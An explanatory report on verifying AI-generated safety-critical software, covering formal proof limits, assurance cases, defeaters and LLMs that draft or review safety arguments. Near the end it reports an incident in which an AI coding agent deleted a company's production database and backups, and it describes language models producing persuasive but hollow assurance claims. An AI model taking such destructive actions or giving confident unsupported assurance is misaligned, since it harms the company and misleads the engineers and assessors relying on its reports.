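| Structural coverage | Other evidence takes its place when proof replaces the tests |
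| Tests on the target computer | Reduce their number, but not remove the need for them |

The condition on tests exists because the aircraft runs the compiled program. A team that has proved a property only for the source code must also show that compilation preserves it. Proofs about machine instructions, like those for Signal, could meet this condition directly.

Structural coverage means little when there are no tests. Instead, an applicant has to show that the proofs fully cover each requirement and that the set of requirements is complete. The applicant also has to look for unintended data flows and for code that serves no requirement. Otherwise, a team could prove every listed requirement and ignore a function that none of them calls for.

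Tests on the target computer remain necessary because a proof relies on a mathematical model of the hardware, and that model may be wrong. The team would still have to run the integration tests for the spoiler routine and check that its output moves the panels.

Embedded Computing Design points out that SPARK can turn contracts, the conditions used in the proof, into checks that run during these tests. If a reading on the real computer violates a precondition, the test reports the problem even if the final output looks right.

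### Proved and still wrong

Suppose a language model instead writes a temperature function that starts `max` at 0 and then compares it with every reading. The result is still at least as high as every reading, so the function meets its contract and the proof succeeds. But on a winter morning when all the sensors read −20 °C, the function returns 0, and the engine controller may inject too little fuel for a cold start.

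The postcondition was too weak. It should also have required the result to equal one of the readings, and the proof would then have failed. Tests at normal engine temperatures would miss the fault too, but one test with negative readings would expose it.

The same weakness can occur in real specifications. One of the Scania contracts requires the brake lights to be enabled when the truck is in either of two operating states and the supply voltage isn't low, but it doesn't specify when they must be disabled. Code that always kept the lights enabled would satisfy this contract, so another of the module's contracts has to rule that out.

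A contract can also be precise but wrong. If the engineer writes 60,000 rpm instead of 6,000, the tool will verify a function that accepts impossible speeds. If the contract for the spoilers repeats the requirement that failed on the wet runway, the proof will show that the routine meets that requirement, and the routine will still fail there.

Other errors come from assumptions about the program's surroundings. `highest` relies on its caller to supply at least one reading. SPARK can check this when the caller is also written in SPARK, but not when it is an unproved C program. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* deals with this by linking the assumptions behind SPARK's proof tool to steps in the development process. A checking tool enforces some of these assumptions, while others, such as those about the boundary between SPARK and ordinary Ada, need peer review.

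Some proofs also cover only inputs below a certain size. A theorem about a different version of zlib, written in Lean, guarantees that decompressing a compressed file restores the original if the file is smaller than 1 GB. The developer kirancodes had a Claude agent run more than 105 million fuzz tests on this program. The tests found no memory faults in the proved code, but they did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses and that the proof assumed was correct.

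Hardware can also violate a proof's assumptions. Claude's library proofs apply to a single-threaded program running on a model of a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover cases where the processor behaves differently from its manual or radiation changes a value in memory.

Concurrency can make even the correct version of `highest` return the wrong value. Suppose the first reading is 90 °C and the second is 105 °C. The function determines that the second is higher, but another task updates that reading to 80 before the function copies it. The function then returns 80, although the first sensor still reads 90. The ordinary proof assumes that the readings don't change while the function runs. Provers can handle shared data, but someone has to describe everything the other tasks might do.

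The contract usually omits timing requirements. The Scania modules run every 10 milliseconds, and a proof that a module calculates the right answer doesn't show that it finishes within that period. Showing that requires a separate analysis of the module's longest running time on the actual processor.

These problems explain why Keles (2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*), though optimistic about formal verification, gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified". People use the phrase for very different claims. Gunton gives the example of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a project to verify its core components in Lean, reviewers found gaps beyond the known limitations.

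### Who checks the specification?

Now that proofs are easier to produce, most of the remaining difficulty lies in the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe this shift in *The proof is in the spec*, drawing on their work at the verification company Runtime Verification. They argue that having AI both formalise a program and prove things about it is a very effective way to find bugs, but doesn't yet establish that the code is correct.

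If one language model writes both the code and its contract, both can contain the same misreading of the requirement, just as code and tests can. The proof would then succeed, and might be more misleading than a passing test because people expect more of a proof. Writing the contract in a separate session, before the code exists, should help, but in Konstantinou's experiment, tests written that way still missed most of the difficult faults.

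Someone who understands the engine or the aircraft therefore has to approve the contract. That person may not be able to read formal notation, and the few people who can may know little about engines. They could review the contract together, or the team could show the specialist examples of what it allows. An engine specialist who had never used a proof tool would notice a problem if shown that the temperature contract allows an answer of 0 °C for readings of −20 and −25 °C.

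Formal proof can leave people with much less to read than code and tests do, though the amount isn't always small. The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. At NASA's recommended rate of 250 lines an hour, inspecting the proofs would take 26,000 hours of meetings, while inspecting the trusted lines would take 104. The estimate of 104 hours is probably too low, because formal specifications are denser than ordinary code. However, some of the trusted lines describe the processor, and other projects could reuse them. Chaudhuri and colleagues had people guide the agent that wrote the specifications and let the proof-writing agents work on their own.

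Testing can also check a specification if there is something to compare it with. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote parts of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, as formal descriptions in Lean. Each description had to match the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before any proof began, and a second agent then reviewed the work. The agents completed 4,071 functions and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

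This works because CPython already effectively defines what Python does. It would also suit a team replacing a trusted brake controller without changing its behaviour. A new controller has no such reference, and matching an older controller would preserve the older one's mistakes.

A team can also test the contract by checking whether deliberately wrong programs satisfy it, much as mutation testing checks whether a set of tests catches deliberate errors. A version of `highest` that always returned 32,767, the largest possible value, would satisfy the weak contract and reveal the missing condition. This method can expose contracts that are too weak, but not ones that contain the wrong number.

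With a good contract, proof can catch errors that reviewers and tests miss. For the engine-speed function, if the team thought of it, the contract could require the stored speed to stay unchanged after a rejected reading. The proof would then fail because the code sets an unrequested default of 800 rpm.

### What is within reach now

Teams can now realistically aim to prove that ordinary sequential code, including existing C, has no run-time errors. The library project is strong evidence for this, although Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove. These proofs would replace many tests for crashes and invalid memory access, and they need little new specification because almost every program shares the requirement not to crash.

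Formal proof is also practical for small pieces of decision logic with clear requirements, such as range checks, the conditions for switching on a warning light and the rules for moving between operating modes. The Scania and FORGE experiments both covered this kind of software. A proof adds little for the spoiler decision, which has only three true-or-false inputs, because eight tests cover every case. Proof is more useful when a function has numerical inputs or its output depends on earlier events.

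Checksums and message encoders are good candidates for formal proof because they have exact mathematical definitions. For the COBS encoder that gave several chatbots trouble, a contract could require the output to contain no zero bytes and the decoder to restore the original message. Both conditions are needed, because an encoder and decoder that left every message unchanged would meet the second but fail the first.

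Proof can also show that an operating system kernel isolates programs that share a computer. In August, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs for the seL4 kernel, completed such a proof for seL4 on a common type of 64-bit ARM processor, under a published list of assumptions. A team could use such a kernel to keep a fault in generated display code from affecting the flight controls, but the flight control code would still need its own evidence.

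Controllers that act on the physical world are harder to verify by proof. A tool could prove that a cruise control never requests braking above 5 m/s² outside an emergency, because this depends only on the program's output. Whether the car keeps a safe distance also depends on its brakes, its tyres and the road. A proof that it does would need a mathematical model of all three, and tests in real cars would have to show that the model was accurate.

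Software with many interacting tasks, tight deadlines or direct control of hardware also needs much more than a proof of each function. Specialists can prove some properties of task interaction, timing and hardware control, but the experiments with generated code for vehicles and robots covered small programs in simplified environments. For such systems, a sensible team would prove the self-contained functions and use the time saved to test how they work together on the real computer.

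## What would an assurance case for AI-written code have to contain?

Formal proofs, test reports and review records each support only part of the conclusion that software is safe to use. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* presents FORGE's proofs as evidence toward an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It says that certification also needs process evidence, tool qualification, validated requirements, independence, configuration management and a review of the case itself.

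### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Stroud (2026) recounts in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* that safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, spread in Britain after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Offshore operators must now show that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. ISO 26262 also calls for a safety case. DO-178C leaves the argument implicit, which is why Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct it.

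A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the function rejects every speed above 6,000 rpm". Evidence consists of concrete facts, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Under the international standard that Stroud quotes, an argument is valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. "All four tests passed, so the code is correct" is not valid, because code can pass four tests and fail a fifth. Adding the premise that the tests cover every possible input makes the argument valid, but that premise is false, so the argument is not sound.

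A defeater is a reason for doubting a claim or the argument for it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log in which the function accepted 6,200 rpm. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, tests run on an earlier version of the function don't show that the claim holds for the current version.

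In eliminative argumentation, engineers write defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) into the case and try to rule out each one. Those they cannot rule out stay in the case as residual risks (Viger, 2025, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*).

### A case for the engine-speed function

The top claim might be that the function that accepts readings from 800 to 6,000 rpm is acceptably safe in this particular engine controller. Five narrower claims support it:

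| Claim | Evidence | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is right | Engine and sensor data behind both limits; approval by the safety assessors | The engine can safely exceed 6,000 rpm on a steep descent |
| The code meets the requirement | A proof, or a test of every possible reading | The contract or the tests contain the same misreading as the code |
| The code does nothing else | A review of each statement against the unit design | The function stores 800 rpm after rejecting a reading |
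| The code fits its time and memory limits | Analysis of the compiled program on the real processor | The team later changed the compiler settings |
| The evidence can be trusted | Provenance record, independent checks, tool qualification, version control | The tests ran on an earlier version |

To support the first claim, which does not depend on the code, someone has to find out where the limits came from and whether they suit this engine. A language model could collect the documents, but an engine specialist has to judge them.

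The second claim is unusually easy to support here because the reading is a 16-bit number, with only 65,536 possible values. At a hundred tests a second, a team could test them all in 11 minutes. It should do this twice, starting with a different stored speed each time, and check that a rejected reading leaves the stored speed unchanged. If the code wrongly replaced the stored speed with a fixed default, that default could match one starting speed by chance, but not both.

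These tests would also give some evidence for the third claim, because they would expose the unrequested default of 800 rpm. But they would miss code that changed some other variable or misbehaved only on its thousandth call, so someone still has to read the ten lines.

The fourth claim needs evidence from the target computer. The function has no loop and allocates no memory, so the analysis should be short.

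If the fifth claim fails, all the others are weaker. Sion and April propose that tests written by the agent that built the program never count as evidence on their own, and that the final report list each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. They avoid a single trust score because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence.

Even with all five claims established, the function could contribute to an accident if another part of the program ignored its return value, so the case for the whole controller has to cover this possibility. Such cases can be long. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

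### The evidence at each lifecycle step

The table assumes that a language model drafts the main work product at each step. The last column combines remedies from earlier sections with others that follow from the problem itself.

| Step | Evidence that standards ask for today | What a language model weakens | What could make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software requirements | Review against the system requirements; safety assessment of derived requirements | Well-written text can hide a gap or an addition that nobody considered | A named engineer responsible for each requirement; specialists who judge concrete examples |
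| Architecture | Review of data flow, control flow and partitioning | The reasons for a choice may exist only in a prompt, or nowhere | Written reasons; conventional analysis of interfaces and timing |
| Unit design | Review against the software requirements | The language model may write the design to match code that already exists | Approval of the design before code generation starts |
| Source code | Review, coding rules and trace links | No author understands the code, and there may be too much to read | A limit on volume; a trace from each statement to the design; proof |
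| Unit tests | Tests based on requirements; structural coverage | Expected results may come from the code | Tests from a separate session, written before the code; human checks of expected results |
| Integration | Tests on the target computer | Components may share a wrong assumption about units or timing | Deliberate faults during tests; analysis of the longest running time |
| System validation | Trials in realistic conditions | Unfamiliar kinds of mistake may reach this step | Longer trials, including conditions missing from the requirements |
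| Configuration management | Version control and an archive | The supplier may change the language model without notice | A provenance record; a fixed version of the language model |

The remedies for unit testing have the best experimental support. In Sion and April's study, for instance, a verifier in a fresh session detected more planted faults than the builder's own tests did. The remedies for requirements and architecture have much less support because they depend on people thinking carefully about text they did not write, and few experiments have measured how well engineers do that in a safety-critical project.

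### Judging the code or judging how it was made

Engineers disagree about whether evidence about the finished code can be enough. Some think assessors should judge code only by what a team can show about it, whoever or whatever wrote it. The FAA says companies are responsible for their work however they create it, which is consistent with this view, but it does not say that evidence about the finished code is enough on its own. Sion and April go further and would have a person inspect the verification contract instead of the code.

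In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones discusses a project in which AI wrote five implementations of a 23,000-line specification, each in a different programming language. Jones concludes that the correctness problem has moved from the code to the specification.

The other side doubts that a language model can take part in the process the standards require. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, also a mailing-list post, Ladkin (2025) asks whether code "developed" by a language model can satisfy DO-178C, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508, and gives the quick answer "no". Ladkin points out that Part 3 of IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements, and says nobody would take seriously a language model's claim to have met them all. Ladkin also knows of no provision for such code in these standards.

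The standards require those documents partly as evidence that competent people followed a controlled process, which is taken as a sign of quality. An engineer who designs the engine-speed function must decide what happens to the stored speed after a rejected reading, and may notice that the requirement doesn't cover this. A language model can produce equally complete documents without anyone having considered the question. NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) make a similar point about safety arguments in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, saying that thinking is the hard part and that automation cannot remove it.

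Ladkin is right about a language model that works alone and certifies its own work, but that answer is too broad if engineers approve the requirements and design, review the code and take responsibility for the documents. DO-178C already allows an unqualified tool if the team verifies all its output, and a standard does not forbid generated code just because it makes no provision for it. Zinovyeva and colleagues take the middle position that AI assistance helps safety-critical work only if companies build it around review, traceability and checks before the code enters the project.

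Judging only the finished code works well when a team can state the required property and check it completely, as with the 65,536 engine speeds, but badly when nobody has thought of the property. Jones mentions a C compiler written by a language model that did very well on correct programs but very badly on incorrect ones, a weakness that most tests using ordinary programs would have missed.

The British nuclear industry asks for both kinds of evidence. Stroud reproduces a scheme from the power company EDF Energy that has two "legs". The first, production excellence, is an assessment of the manufacturer's process against the relevant standards, with requirements that depend on the safety class. If the process falls short, compensating measures must make up for the gaps. The second leg is a set of independent checks on the product, such as static analysis and statistical testing. A team cannot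 count the same technique toward both legs.

That last rule would suit generated code well. The static analysis and unit tests in Kirchner and Knoll's cruise-control pipeline helped produce the code, so they would count toward the first leg. A team would need different tests or another kind of analysis for the second leg.

### How many hours without failure are enough?

If only the finished code mattered, a team might hope to make up for missing process evidence by testing the code for a very long time. A short calculation shows how much assurance such testing can provide.

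Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). With 95% confidence, we can rule out any rate that would produce such a failure-free run less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the rate at which:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

After 3,000 hours without a failure, for example, the upper bound is about one failure per 1,000 hours. Supporting a bound of one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. The table shows how long this testing would take with 1,000 computers running day and night. The SIL limits come from IEC 61508 and apply to dangerous failures of functions that operate continuously.

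| Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours (SIL 2) | 3 million | 125 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

These limits apply to a whole safety function, including its hardware, so the limit for the software alone would have to be lower. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that someone notices every failure and that the software does not change. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, a single failure during testing would raise the required test time from about 3 billion hours to 4.7 billion, and repairing the software would normally mean restarting the tests. Generating a new version in minutes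 helps little if each version needs its own tests.

Testing can therefore compensate for weaker process evidence at the lower levels, if the team can reproduce realistic conditions, but not at the highest levels. Running 1,000 computers for a year without failure gives 8.76 million hours, which supports a rate of about one failure per 2.9 million hours. A target of one failure per billion hours is more than 300 times stricter. Simulations that run faster than real time can add hours, but they reveal only failures that can occur in the simulation.

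Defenders of product evidence can fairly reply that the traditional process has never demonstrated such a failure rate either. Assessors accept that process partly because critical software developed with it has a long record in service. Generated code has no comparable record, and testing before release cannot create one. Proof and exhaustive testing do not rely on a failure rate, but competent people still have to question the specification.

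### Raising the demands with the integrity level

No standard yet sets out how the extra evidence for generated code should grow with the integrity level. A scale that followed DO-178C's existing steps might look like this, with each level adding to the one before:

| Level | What DO-178C already adds | Reasonable additions for generated code |
|---|---|---|
| D | Tests against the software requirements | A provenance record; a person checks the expected results |
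| C | Source code reviews and statement coverage | An engineer traces every statement to the design; some tests stay hidden from the coding agent |
| B | Independent checks and decision coverage | The reviewer did not write the prompt and interprets the design without the language model's explanation |
| A | Stronger evidence for the same claims, including MC/DC | Proof or exhaustive testing of the critical logic, with qualified tools where the team relies on their results |

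At Level D, the additions would take little effort, and a team might keep most of the time saved by generating the code. At Level A, the extra work could easily take longer than writing a small function by hand. If a Level A function is too complicated to prove or test exhaustively, it may be better for an engineer to write it and a language model to look for faults. The engineer would still understand the code, and a wrong suggestion from the model would do less harm.

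This scale is stricter on generated code than on handwritten code of the same measured quality, and an assessor might object to that. The difference should shrink if companies collect good evidence that the usual reviews catch a language model's mistakes as reliably as an engineer's.

### Language models that write assurance cases

Writing a long assurance case takes months, so researchers have also tried to automate it. In an early experiment, *Trusta* (2023) compared 57 fragments of human-written assurance cases with versions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Average similarity in meaning was mostly between 50% and 80%. Similarity is a poor measure of soundness because nearly identical sentences can make very different claims, such as "the function rejects speeds above 6,000 rpm" and "the function rejects speeds above 60,000 rpm".

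Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, eight of which reported a study of how well the method worked. In four works, researchers asked language models about notation, such as what elements a diagram can contain, although the answers are in online manuals. In six, researchers tested whether language models could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. These examples had appeared before the language models' training ended, so the models might have been repeating them. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what a real project needs.

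The two researchers found no evidence of an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any field. Their survey dates from May 2025, and current language models are much more capable. But a newer model's higher score on the same published examples would not show that its ability generalises in this way.

Finding reasons to doubt an assurance case may be a safer use of language models. Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 171 such reasons, called defeaters, for two real assurance cases, one for an adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. About 52% were concrete about what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. People alone found about 23% of the defeaters in that study, and the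 language model alone found about 30%.

Viger argues that a hallucinated defeater wastes time but does not make the system less safe, because it creates false doubt rather than false confidence. This is a good reason to prefer generated doubts to generated reassurance. But a team that has worked through a long list of plausible doubts may believe it has considered everything, when it may have missed doubts like the 23% that only people found.

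People also disagree about which defeaters are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) re-examined the ratings two reviewers had given this set. They found Cohen's kappa values from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 52% figure therefore depends a good deal on who did the rating.

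Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to rate defeaters automatically and reported an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84. That score counts a rating as correct if it matches either reviewer. Against each reviewer separately, the classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It gave the top rating in 169 of 184 judgements, while the reviewers did so in 102 and 125. The reported improvement in agreement is also weak evidence, because it covers only defeaters on which the reviewers had disagreed. On those, almost any third opinion would agree with each reviewer more than they agreed with each other.

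### Language models that review assurance cases

Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four assurance cases: two for automotive systems, one for a drug infusion pump and one for messaging software. They varied the prompts and review criteria and repeated the runs, which produced 960 reviews. The models also rated the cases from 1 (correct) to 5 (totally flawed).

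Their average ratings were similar, mostly around 3, but they rarely agreed on a particular case. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the same measure for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. These values somewhat overstate the disagreement, because the measure treats a 2 and a 3 as being as different as a 1 and a 5. Still, a company could not assume that two such reviewers would agree.

All four language models hallucinated. The infusion pump case mistakenly used the label G3 for two claims, one about giving too much of a drug and one about giving too little. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, although the second had some. The models also failed to find all the duplicate labels and missed some claims that had no support.

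The language models' reviews were more useful for checking form than substance. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), DeepSeek-R1's reviews with the most detailed prompt averaged 1.9 for usefulness on structure and 3.0 on whether the argument held up. One person rated all the reviews and had no list of known flaws to compare them with, so we cannot tell from the study what share of the real flaws the models found.

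Yu and colleagues report that Diemert and colleagues (2025) identified four common uses of language models in assurance work, proposed seven more and developed a way to weigh the risks of each use against its benefits. Such a comparison should include the time people need to check the output. Graydon and Lehman doubt that automating the typing would save much, and suggest that checklists of common arguments and defeaters might help engineers as much.

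### Persuasive but hollow cases

A generated assurance case could be well organised and convincing even if nobody had done the thinking behind it. Graydon and Lehman describe a Google search for safety cases for "PES", which in this field presumably meant programmable electronic systems. Google's AI overview described how to build a safety case and then covered masks, gloves and body suits, apparently treating PES as personal protective equipment. In an example from Viger, an engineer gets an assurance from a language model that a car can brake safely at night because of its infrared sensors, but the car has none.

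An engineer who knows the product would notice both mistakes, but outside reviewers usually know less about it than its developers do. Yu and colleagues note that reviewers of long cases may have to search for the argument and end up checking mainly how the document is presented. Good presentation used to be at least weak evidence that someone had worked carefully on a case, but a language model can now present any case well.

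An accurate account of the rules is not evidence that anyone followed them. Stroud cites an April 2026 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

The most dangerous hollow argument may contain no false statement. Suppose a generated case claims that the engine-speed function does nothing beyond its requirement, and cites a report of 100% structural coverage. The report is genuine and its figure is correct, but coverage was also 100% when the function contained the unrequested default. A reviewer who only checks that every claim has evidence would approve this argument. To reject it, the reviewer has to consider whether the evidence could have looked the same if the claim were false.

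Engineers can reduce the risk by writing the main claims and arguments before they see the results, and by using a language model to look for flaws in those claims and arguments. Scripts can confirm that every cited document exists and refers to the right version of the code. An engineer then has to open each document and explain, without the language model's help, why it supports the claim.
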